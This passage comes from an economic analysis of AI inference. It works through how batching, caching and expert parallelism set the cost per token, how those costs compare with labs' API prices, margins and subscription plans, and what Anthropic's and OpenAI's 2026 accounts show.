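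Operators avoid this by batching requests, so that the server reads the weights once to write the next token for the whole group. Larger batches make each user wait longer for each token because each pass involves more work. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, a roughly 30-fold drop.

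A server can only batch requests that arrive at about the same time. An operator with few users has to run small batches or make people wait.

### Getting more out of each chip

Prompt caching reduces the operator's computation and the buyer's bill. The server keeps the key-value cache after answering a request, so a later request that begins with the same text skips prefill for that part. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, a coding agent sends a request of 236,500 tokens. The server reads 234,900 of them from the cache, processes the other 1,600 and generates 390 tokens in response.

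Caches are limited by the memory available. When SemiAnalysis ran Kimi K3 on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, the model's weights left room for about 3.25 million tokens of cache. With more than eight simultaneous coding sessions, the server kept discarding text that it soon needed again, and the cache supplied less than 10% of the prompt, when it could have supplied 95%. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports better results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a smaller model. One B300 server handled 384 sessions and found 91% of the text in its fastest memory. A B200 server, which has less of that memory, handled 196 sessions and found 73% there and almost 20% more in slower, cheaper memory.

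Large operators also run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, because when the same chips do both, every new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. They can then match the size of each group to their traffic, since summarising long documents takes more prefill machines and long chains of reasoning take more decode machines. The caches have to cross the network between the groups, and Patel and colleagues calculate that a prompt of about 8,000 tokens produces roughly 500 megabytes of cache with the open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

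Speculative decoding speeds up token generation. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one token. Some models have the guesser built in, which is called multi-token prediction. In one benchmark, Patel and colleagues found that multi-token prediction cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1 from 25.1 cents per million tokens to 5.7 cents. Speculative decoding helps less when batches are large, because they leave less spare arithmetic capacity for checking guesses. Operators with small batches therefore gain more from it, which offsets some of the disadvantage of having fewer users.

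The remaining technique, spreading a model's experts over many chips, depends most on size. Most frontier models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Each of its expert layers has 256 experts, of which a token uses eight. Running the model on 64 chips instead of eight reduces the number of experts each chip holds per layer from 32 to four. That frees memory for caches, and each expert receives tokens from eight times as many chips, so each reading of its weights processes eight times as many tokens. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), a calculation from hardware specifications, likewise finds that output per machine rises as more machines share the model.

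The chips have to exchange tokens at every such layer, so they need fast links. Nvidia's rack systems join 72 chips with links seven to ten times as fast as those in an ordinary data-centre network. Patel and colleagues found that, at 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in such a rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a similar chip in an eight-chip server.

Nishball and colleagues report that the same B300 chip produces about 1,000 tokens a second without these techniques, about 8,000 with separate machines and widely spread experts, and about 14,000 when multi-token prediction is added.

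Demand also varies over the day. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran its models on all its serving machines during busy daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night. Atlas Cloud reports that DeepSeek used a peak of 278 servers and an average of 226.75 over one 24-hour period, so only 82% of the cost of those 278 servers went to serving. A lab can always use idle chips for research, but a host has to find customers in other time zones or sell batch jobs that can wait until night. If a host had no batch jobs and its customers all worked the same 40-hour week, its chips would have work during only 24% of the hours in the week.

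### What a million tokens cost

All this comes together in one formula:

> cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation) × 1,000,000

Utilisation is the share of full-load output that the operator sells. If eight chips cost $24 an hour and can process 36 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost 67 cents at full utilisation and $2.22 at 30%.

Actual figures for 2026 are much lower. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of owning and running one chip in Nvidia's GB300 rack at $2.36 an hour, and $1.84 for the older GB200. Using its InferenceX benchmark, which replays recorded coding sessions on many kinds of chip, SemiAnalysis measured 17,187 tokens a second per GB300 chip with the open-weight model GLM 5.3 when each user received 130 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison* gives 9,830 tokens a second per GB200 chip at a faster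 252 tokens a second per user.

| | Hourly cost | Tokens per hour at full load | Cost per million at 100% use | Cost per million at 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, eight chips | $24.00 | 36 million | $0.67 | $2.22 |
| GLM 5.3 on one GB300 chip | $2.36 | 61.9 million | $0.038 | $0.127 |
| GLM 5.3 on one GB200 chip | $1.84 | 35.4 million | $0.052 | $0.173 |

The formula almost exactly reproduces SemiAnalysis' own results of 3.7 and 5.3 cents. The two chips ran at different speeds, so the rows don't show which is better value.

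The low figures need careful interpretation. They count every prompt token, including those read from the cache at almost no cost, which are the great majority in coding sessions. A host that rents its chips also pays for their owner's profit. Where prefill and decode run on separate chips, the benchmark divides the output by only one of the two groups, which overstates each chip's productivity.

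Whether a host makes money can depend on how busy its machines are. Patel and colleagues estimate that Crusoe, a cloud company, spends at most 22.6 cents per million tokens read and $2.96 per million written to run DeepSeek R1, assuming its machines are never idle. It charges $1.35 and $5.40. On those figures, a request with 8,000 tokens read and 1,000 written brings in 1.62 cents and costs 0.48 cents. Crusoe would keep 71% of the price at full load and about 51% if its machines were busy 60% of the time, and it would break even at 29%.

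The formula also helps rank the advantages of size. Paying 20% less for chips saves 20% on each token, while raising utilisation from 30% to 80% saves more than 60%. In the B300 example, the software techniques together cut costs by more than 90%.

### DeepSeek's accounts for one day

Developers rarely publish what serving their models costs, but DeepSeek did for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. Its figures are still a useful check on the benchmarks, although the hardware and prices are out of date.

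DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reposts DeepSeek's own disclosure, reports that the company's models read 608 billion tokens in one day, 56% of them from cache, and wrote 168 billion. DeepSeek put the cost of its machines for the day at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 an hour per chip. That is 11 cents per million tokens read or written, or 52 cents per million tokens written if the whole cost is assigned to those.

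DeepSeek's *open infra index* also reports that each server read 73,700 tokens a second or wrote 14,800. At those rates, the day's traffic needed about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing. The total of 226 almost exactly matches the reported average of 226.75.

The disclosure's best-known figure, a profit of 545% of cost, is hypothetical. DeepSeek calculated it by pricing every token at the rate for R1, its most expensive model, which gave revenue of $562,027. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) explains that real revenue was lower because V3 cost less than R1, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night. The costs exclude staff and training, and no auditor checked the figures. The disclosure is good evidence of how cheaply DeepSeek could produce tokens, but not of what it earned.

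Outsiders soon built a similar system. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that by May, the free program SGLang was running DeepSeek's model on 12 servers with a total of 96 Nvidia H100 chips. Each server read 52,300 tokens a second and wrote 22,300. DeepSeek ran about 19 times as many servers on an average day, but its output per server was not dramatically higher. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because DeepSeek's come from real users and include cached text, while LMSYS used prompts of exactly 2,000 tokens.

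### Where the gains level off

Once a model runs on a group of chips large enough to use all these techniques, and has enough traffic to fill them, adding a second group doubles both output and cost, so the cost per token stays the same. The relevant scale is therefore the traffic needed to fill one efficient group with one model.

At SemiAnalysis' figure of 17,187 tokens a second for each GB300 chip, a rack of 72 chips would process roughly 107 billion tokens a day. The true number is probably lower because of the way the benchmark counts chips. About 640 people, each using as many tokens as a SemiAnalysis employee, would fill the rack if they spread their work evenly around the clock.

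An operator can start with much less. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a run of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models at 2.8 trillion parameters, on B300 chips. Each chip processed 6,083 tokens a second, at about 10 cents per million tokens and 50 tokens a second per user. At that rate, one eight-chip server handles about 4.2 billion tokens a day.

The larger hosts are well past this point. Fireworks says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, according to Activant Capital, which would fill more than 230 such racks. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in a month by May 2026, according to Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), or a little over 100 trillion a day. That is about four times Fireworks' volume, and it includes free products such as the AI summaries in Google's search results. (Tokens from a small model cost far less to make than tokens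 from a large one, so such totals say little about the amount of hardware behind them.)

A host's traffic is spread over many models, though, so its total doesn't show whether each model fills its machines. If a model with 5 billion tokens a day had a whole rack to itself, it would use about 5% of the rack's capacity, and each token would cost about 20 times as much as at full load. Hosts can put such a model on a single server, but then it can't use the techniques that need many chips. Customised models make the problem worse, and nearly all of Fireworks' volume comes from them. Fireworks deals with this by keeping one copy of a base model in memory with a small set of changes for each customised version, so requests to different versions can share the base model.

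A large application company might fill its own machines. Harvey's forecast for June 2026 works out to more than 400 billion tokens a day, enough to fill about four racks if they all went to one model. But Harvey uses several models, and lawyers mostly work in the daytime. Buying from a host lets it share the chips with customers who work at other hours.

Larger systems can also be less cost-effective. With the open-weight model MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that eight-chip servers gave more output per dollar than the racks. One reason was a bottleneck in the software that sends each conversation to the machine holding its cache, which has more work to do as conversations grow in number and length. The racks also lacked well-tuned software for spreading that model over many chips.

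Speed also limits the advantage of scale. Very fast answers require small batches, which don't benefit from thousands of other users or from 72 linked chips. Patel and colleagues found that the rack's lead over eight-chip servers had nearly gone at 130 tokens a second per user. At 200 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* puts the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, at $1.41 per million tokens on B300 servers and $2.10 on the GB300 rack. Speed also raises costs for everyone. Running DeepSeek R1 at 125 tokens a second instead of 50 raised the cost of its output from about 56 cents per million tokens to around $4. Similarly, Anthropic's "fast mode" for Opus 4.6 offered 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price.

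A lab or a large host can still gain by selling both fast and slow service. The program TileRT, for instance, reaches very high speeds on ordinary Nvidia chips by serving one request at a time on each server. Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for their premium services. Because TileRT runs on the same kind of chips as the slow service, an operator can move servers between the two as demand changes through the day, which is easier with hundreds of servers than with three.

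### What only the largest buyers get

The benchmarks cover chips that any company can buy or rent. The largest companies also design their own, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.9%, according to Wing, so most of the price of an Nvidia chip is above the cost of making it. A company that designs its own chips avoids that margin, but it has to pay for the design work and still buys manufacturing and memory from others. Wing cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that shipments of custom chips will grow 44.6% in 2026, compared with 16.1% for chips like Nvidia's.

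Anthropic rents both kinds of chip in large quantities but doesn't design them. Epoch AI reports that Amazon aims to bring a gigawatt of Trainium capacity online for Anthropic in 2026. The savings per token are hard to estimate because InferenceX had no results for TPUs or Trainium by late August 2026, and the makers don't publish comparable costs. This is the biggest gap in the public evidence about the labs' production costs, and the labs could have a substantial advantage that this evidence doesn't show.

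Discounts on Nvidia's own equipment seem to matter less. Nishball and colleagues say Nvidia charges large and small buyers similar prices for chips but charges smaller cloud companies much more for networking equipment. In their comparison, a smaller cloud company that paid 94% more for networking paid only about 10% more for the whole system.

Long contracts protect a buyer when rents rise. Epoch AI says the hourly price of chips had gone up about 30% by May 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. That increase would raise the GB300 figure in the table from 3.8 to about 5 cents. A host that rents month to month pays the higher rate at once, while a lab that signed earlier keeps the old one. But size doesn't guarantee a low price, as SpaceX's charges to the labs show.

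New chips could widen the gap for a while. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour to own but produces tokens at about two-thirds of the GB200's cost per token at ordinary speeds, and a third at 200 tokens a second. The estimate relies on tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on an early sample, and SemiAnalysis hadn't verified the results. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) expect Rubin's lead to grow as the software matures. CoreWeave rents out chips, so labs may not be the only ones with early access.

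The last advantage is having engineers who can write kernels, the programs that tell a chip how to do each calculation. Kernels need rewriting for every new chip and many new models, and few people write them well. Together AI, a host, has a team of 15 to 20. Even very large companies may lack such engineers. Activant Capital points out that Microsoft, which has its own chip programme, built Fireworks' system into its cloud service instead of trying to reproduce it.

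Much of this work ends up in free software. When DeepSeek V4 came out in 2026, it ran very badly on AMD's chips. SemiAnalysis reports that within 26 days, AMD's engineers had made the free program SGLang serve it more than 100 times as fast. The improvement was free to anyone using SGLang. Quilici and colleagues found that vLLM, the other main free program, roughly matched Nvidia's own serving software on MiniMax M3. The makers of vLLM and SGLang each say their program runs on about 400,000 chips. Patel and colleagues report that the labs and the more advanced hosts, including Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks, all use separate prefill machines and spread experts widely.

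A large enough operator can still gain by hiring its own team to write serving software. Suppose the team costs $20 million a year (an invented figure) and makes serving 10% cheaper, which is Activant's estimate of the advantage of private software on unmodified models. If serving costs 4 cents per million tokens, the team saves 0.4 cents per million and pays for itself at about 14 trillion tokens a day. Fireworks handles more than that. For a host with one full rack, the same team would add about 50 cents per million tokens, more than ten times the cost of the chips.

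## What the labs charge for tokens and what they keep

The labs charge far more than the few cents per million tokens that serving costs in the benchmarks, and their prices are similar. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol each cost $2 and $10. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each cost $4 and $20, although Google gave back half the price in credits until the end of November.

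### The price of a coding session

An agent mostly rereads text it has already sent, so its bill depends heavily on what the lab charges for cached text. The prices in the table come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The last column gives the cost of a session in which a coding agent reads 3 million tokens, 90% of them from the cache, and writes 10,000.

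| Model | Reading, per million | Writing, per million | Rereading from cache | Storing in cache | The coding session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $10 | $3.94 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $0.40 | $10 | $4.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $5 | $2.24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | no extra charge | $1.94 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $0.15 | no extra charge until January 2027 | $1.46 |
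| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $1.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $2.50 | $1.12 |

On Opus 5.5, rereading 2.7 million tokens from the cache costs 54 cents. The 300,000 new tokens cost $1.50, which includes the 25% Anthropic adds to its normal input rate for keeping text in the cache for five minutes. The 10,000 output tokens cost 20 cents. The total is $2.24, or 74 cents per million tokens. Without caching, the same session would cost $12.20, or $4.05 per million.

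Small differences in the caching rules can matter more than the list price. Fable 5.2 and Astra have the same list price, but the session costs 14% more on Astra because OpenAI charges twice as much to reread cached text. However, OpenAI keeps the text for 30 minutes for $10, while Anthropic charges the same amount for five minutes. If a programmer using Opus 5.5 has 200,000 tokens in the five-minute cache and takes a ten-minute break, storing them again costs $1, whereas rereading them from the cache would have cost 4 cents.

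Anthropic cut the list price of its Opus models by a fifth between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5, and halved the rate for cached text from a tenth of the normal price to a twentieth. The example session would have cost $3.48 on Opus 4.7, so its price fell by more than a third.

The effective price falls further when more of the tokens are read from the cache. SemiAnalysis gives an example of a coding request with 236,500 tokens, almost all of them cached. On Opus 5.5 it would cost 6.3 cents, or 27 cents per million tokens, and the cached text would account for three-quarters of the bill.

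### Discounts and surcharges

Besides the half-price batch rate, which all three labs offer, OpenAI discounts some background requests by 30% if it can take up to two hours to finish them, and by 40% if it can take up to eight. Anthropic charges double for its fast mode on Opus 5.5, and OpenAI charges three times the normal price for its fastest service and will charge six times from March 2027. The labs add 10% to keep processing within a particular region, which matters to companies whose clients restrict where their documents can go.

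Every model in the table costs five times as much per token written as per token read. The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) attributes the gap to the scarcity of the fast memory that writing depends on. It adds that a price cut reduces the lab's gross margin unless the lab has better hardware or keeps its machines busier.

Prices per token can also mislead because labs split text into tokens in different ways. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards produce about 30% more tokens from the same text than its earlier ones. A document that was a million tokens on an older model is about 1.3 million on Opus 5.5, so it costs about $5.20 to read instead of $4.

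Large buyers negotiate lower token prices. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has been moving corporate customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel. Customers commit to a minimum amount of spending in exchange for cheaper tokens. By the end of September they had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, up from $10.8 billion in June, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, averaging about $1.7 billion each. An application company that spends a few million dollars a year probably gets much smaller discounts.

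These discounts have so far had a modest effect on Anthropic's total revenue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts together took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

Outsiders who estimate a lab's revenue from its computing capacity have to guess the average price after all this. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, assumed $1.75 per million tokens for Anthropic in 2026 and estimated $45 billion in revenue. At 99 cents per million, SemiAnalysis's estimate for agent work on Opus 4.7, the same tokens would bring in about $25 billion.

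### How much of the price a lab keeps

SemiAnalysis' benchmark gives a rough idea of the margin on the 27-cent request. In that benchmark, GLM 5.3 costs 4 to 5 cents per million tokens on fully used chips. If Opus 5.5 cost the same to run, Anthropic would keep 80% to 86% of the price. If Opus needed three times as much computing per token, Anthropic would keep 41% to 57%. This method can't narrow the range because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models.

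Published margins for the labs vary even more widely, mainly because they take different costs off revenue.

| Company and period | Margin | Costs taken off revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, up to spring 2026 | 38%, rising to over 70% | Serving | Estimate by SemiAnalysis |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | about 44% | Cost of revenue, inferred from computing data | Estimate by PitchBook (2026) |
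| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 85% | Serving tokens to customers | Calculated from Kahn's account of the company's filing |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 52% | All computing, including research | Calculated from figures in the filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 42% | All computing, including research | Calculated from figures in the filing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | near 70% | Computing for paying customers | Press reports |
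| OpenAI, 2025 | 33% | All costs of revenue | Press reports |

The two rows for OpenAI describe the same business in the same year. About 30 cents of each dollar of revenue went on computing for paying customers, which leaves the 70% margin. The 33% margin also subtracts another 37 cents of other costs of revenue, probably for serving free users. The 70% is the relevant figure for what a lab saves by using its own tokens, while the 33% is a better guide to whether the whole business can pay for its research.

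Labs also report sales through cloud companies differently. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, notes that Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for tokens that cost the lab $30 to serve, and the cloud company keeps $20. A lab that reports only its own $80 has a gross margin of 62.5%. A lab that reports the full $100 has a gross margin of 50% if it books the cloud company's $20 as a cost of revenue, and 70% if it books it as marketing.

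Anthropic's filing helps to test the outside estimates. Sacra puts the company's second-quarter revenue at 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, so this spending took 48% of revenue. Sacra warns that the ratio isn't a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. Serving paying customers therefore cost at most 48% of revenue, which means the serving margin was at least 52%.

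PitchBook estimated 44% before Anthropic had published any accounts. That estimate now looks too low, unless Anthropic's payments to cloud partners and its other non-computing costs of revenue were very large.

Kahn reports more directly that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, a margin of 85%. Kahn also puts computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion, which brings the total to $12.1 billion. But subtracting Sacra's third-quarter total from its nine-month total leaves only $8.9 billion for all computing in the first half. Both accounts draw on Anthropic's filings, and neither explains the difference. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research budget, including salaries, but that is a guess.

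The growth figures are another reason for caution about the 85%. Kahn reports that serving costs rose 135% in a year while revenue rose 1,300%. If the serving margin did reach 85%, it was only about 12% in the first half of 2025. New chips, better software and higher-priced models could explain a large jump, but a rise from 12% to 85% in one year is hard to accept without knowing what Anthropic counts as serving costs in each period.

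22V Research assumed that Anthropic sells half of its capacity to customers. If half of the $8.9 billion went to serving them, the margin for the first half was about 73%, close to SemiAnalysis' estimate. A serving margin of 70% or more therefore seems likely, but that conclusion depends on either 22V's assumption or Kahn's figure. Only the lower limit follows from the quarterly totals.

A lab with a 70% margin has a larger cost advantage than the lab in the earlier example, which saved 40% on each token. An application company that spends 10% of its price on tokens would face a cost gap of 7% of that price instead of 4%, and one that spends 80% would face a gap of 56% instead of 32%.

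### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares, and added third-quarter results a week later. The 2026 figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly results come from investor documents that journalists have seen.

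| Billions of dollars, 2026 | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 5.6 | 9.9 | – | – |
| Operating result | +1.0 | −0.6 | – | – |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.2 | +2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

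Anthropic's adjusted figures leave out share-based pay and non-cash charitable charges, which came to about $3 billion in the third quarter. They replace the preliminary figures that Patience reported, with an adjusted margin of 11%. OpenAI's adjusted loss also leaves out share-based pay. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts that pay at $2.6 billion for the quarter. With it included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion.

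Anthropic's net loss grew to $104 billion over nine months, but $94 billion of that was the non-cash effect of its financing agreements, which does not affect what a token costs. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the same period.

As Anthropic grew, the share of its revenue spent on computing fell from about 72% in the first quarter to 48% in the second, then rose to 58% in the third. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to a $2 billion donation-matching charge and $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than the same computing on multi-year contracts. Short-term computing made up about half of its computing that quarter.

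If computing bought without a long contract costs twice as much as computing bought with one, Anthropic would have saved $2.5 billion by signing earlier. Computing would then have taken about 43% of its revenue, and its operating loss would have become a profit of about $1.9 billion. Anthropic, one of the world's largest buyers of computing, was paying the higher rate for half of its supply because its customers' demand had grown faster than its contracts.

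That also weakens a lab's advantage over the application companies it supplies. If serving costs a lab 30 cents per dollar of token sales on machines under a long contract, it costs 60 cents on machines that are twice as expensive. While the lab is renting extra machines at that price, each additional token its own products use costs it 40% less than its customers pay, rather than 70% less.

The second quarter may also have looked better than usual because Anthropic paid SpaceX a reduced rate in May and June, while it was starting to use SpaceX's machines. The newsletter Analytics Drift reports the reduced rate, citing SpaceX's filing. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, the two months would have cost $2.5 billion, so a discount of about 40% would account for all of Anthropic's operating profit that quarter. Anthropic may have paid less partly because fewer machines were running.

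OpenAI's latest results show its revenue growing faster than its losses. It lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, on the adjusted measure, and $1.09 in the third. The Straits Times attributes the recovery in sales to new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have become public, though not through a regulator. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that they show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 spent for each dollar earned. About 81% of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Much of what OpenAI charged for its products in 2025 therefore went to a company that sells its own AI products.

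A lab can lose this much and still have a serving margin near 70%, so when OpenAI cuts prices, an application company can't tell from the accounts whether the new price still covers the cost of serving.

### Computing that the labs pay for years ahead

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half of that falls before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. In the twelve months from the end of September, $69.8 billion comes due, slightly more than a year of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate.

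Some of that money may go on equipment that lasts several years, so it won't all count as a cost at once. If it all did, Anthropic would need about $120 billion in revenue over those twelve months to keep bringing in $1.72 for each dollar of computing, as it did in the third quarter. Sacra estimates its revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses.

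Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. Kahn reports that many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Contracts with minimum spending shift some of the risk to customers, but the $13.8 billion they had committed by September would cover only a fifth of the payments Anthropic owes over the next year.

These contracts change what it costs a lab to serve one more request. While machines are scarce, the lab has to rent more or turn away a paying customer. If demand falls short, an extra request runs on machines the lab has already paid for and costs it little more than electricity. The lab would then gain from selling tokens at almost any price, either to application companies or through its own products.

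That would also complicate the test for predatory pricing. A lab with idle machines on long contracts saves very little by not serving a customer, so even a very low subscription price could pass under the European Commission's measure of average avoidable cost. The longer-run measure would still include the cost of the machines.

### Whether prices have to cover training

Once a lab has trained a model, the training cost is sunk. If it charges $4 for tokens that cost $1 to serve, it gains $3 whether the training run cost $100 million or $10 billion. When rivals compete hard for the same customers, the price can fall towards $1, however much the lab spent on training.

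A lab that never recovers its training costs, however, can't keep training unless investors keep paying. In practice, the revenue from one model pays for the next, which can make a healthy lab look unprofitable. Suppose a lab trains a model for $1 billion and earns $2.5 billion from it after serving costs, while spending $3 billion on the successor. Its accounts show a loss of $0.5 billion, although the first model earned two and a half times its training cost. If the successor brings in only $2 billion, the lab loses money on that model, but it finds out only after spending the $3 billion.

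Anthropic's prices appear to have recently covered its current research as well as the cost of serving its models. In the second quarter it had $974 million left after all operating costs, or 8% of revenue. The share would have been similar in the third quarter without the $2 billion charge for matching donations. Revenue grew very fast in both quarters, so these results don't show that prices would still cover research if revenue stopped rising, especially with payments for computing growing so quickly. OpenAI's prices did not cover its research in either quarter.

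The filing also gives an idea of how much research Anthropic's customers pay for. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. Serving customers accounted for 15 cents by Kahn's figure, or 27 cents if half of the computing went to serving. The other 27 to 40 cents of computing presumably went mostly to research.

How much this helps Anthropic's own products depends on whether their users contribute at the same rate as customers who pay by usage. In the first nine months of 2026, subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue and usage charges the other 79%. If subscribers used 21% of the tokens, Anthropic would earn as much per token from them as from everyone else. If they used 40%, it would earn only about two-fifths as much, and customers who pay by usage, including application companies, would be paying for a disproportionate share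 of the research.

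## Whether labs sell their own products below what rivals pay

Individuals and small businesses mostly buy the labs' products through flat monthly subscriptions. Anthropic sells Claude plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month. OpenAI sells ChatGPT plans at the same prices and added a $500 plan in autumn 2026. Someone who asks a few questions a week pays as much as someone on the same plan who runs coding agents all day. An application company that serves the heavier user pays its supplier for every token.

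### What a flat fee buys

The labs cap how much a subscriber can use, but they don't state the cap in tokens. Subscribers see only the percentage they have used of a five-hour limit and a seven-day limit. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) explains that a monthly fee in effect buys credits, which each model uses up at its own rates for reading, rereading and writing text. Those rates don't follow the API price list, so the same $200 plan is worth more on some models and tasks than on others.

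In June 2026 SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic, ran long coding tasks until it used up the weekly limits, and calculated what the same tokens would have cost through the API. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* describes the method, and TechSpot reports the results. For its October figures, SemiAnalysis sent repeated requests that used mostly one type of token and recorded how far the usage meter moved. This gave it a rate for each type, which it could apply to any mix of work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports the October dollar amounts.

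| Plan at $200 a month | Date | Most it could buy, at API prices |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pro | June 2026 | about $14,000 |
| Claude Max | June 2026 | about $8,000 |
| ChatGPT Pro, using GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | about $2,897 |
| Claude Max, using Fable 5.1 up to its cap | October 2026 | about $2,485, which uses half of the plan |

A subscriber reaches these ceilings only by keeping agents busy through most of the month, but the limits are high enough for real users to benefit. At SemiAnalysis' effective price for agent work on Opus 4.7, $8,000 pays for about 8 billion tokens, so one $200 plan would have covered the usage of the firm's average employee.

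The June and October figures come from different methods and models, so the fall between them doesn't measure how much the labs cut their plans. OpenAI did halve the allowance on its $200 plan in the autumn, but a plan's dollar value can also fall without the subscriber losing any usage. When OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-6.1 Sol, it kept the plans' token limits the same, so their Sol allowance was worth less. Measured at API prices, an Anthropic plan offered about five times as much usage of Opus 5.5 as an OpenAI plan offered of Sol, both mid-priced models.

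In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reports that over 30 days on two $100 plans, he used $1,199.79 worth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and $980.37 worth of OpenAI's Codex. He calls himself a moderately heavy user.

### The squeeze test on a $200 plan

A subscription fails the price-squeeze test if an equally efficient rival charging the same price could not cover its bill for the same tokens and its other costs.

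Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month for tokens that would cost a rival 82 cents per million, close to the 74 cents worked out earlier for a coding session on Opus 5.5. The lab's serving margin is 75%. The table shows the result for two invented levels of use.

| Per subscriber, per month | 150 million tokens | 600 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the plan | $200 | $200 |
| Rival's token bill | $123 | $492 |
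| Left for the rival's other costs | $77 | −$292 |
| Lab's cost of serving the tokens | $31 | $123 |
| Left for the lab's other costs and training | $169 | $77 |

With 600 million tokens, the rival loses $292 before paying its engineers. With 150 million, it has $77 left, which would cover the other costs of many software products.

The rival's token bill reaches $200 at about 244 million tokens a month, and the lab's serving cost reaches $200 at about 976 million. Between those volumes, $200 covers the lab's tokens but not the rival's, purely because the lab uses them at cost. Above 976 million, the lab loses money too, and it can keep offering the plan to such users only if other customers or investors make up the loss.

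Willison's month falls into the second group. At a 75% margin, his Claude Code use cost Anthropic about $300, and he paid $100. Even at the 85% margin that Kahn reports, it cost $180. At a 75% margin, someone who used the full $8,000 allowance would have cost the lab about $2,000 and paid $200.

### What the average subscriber uses

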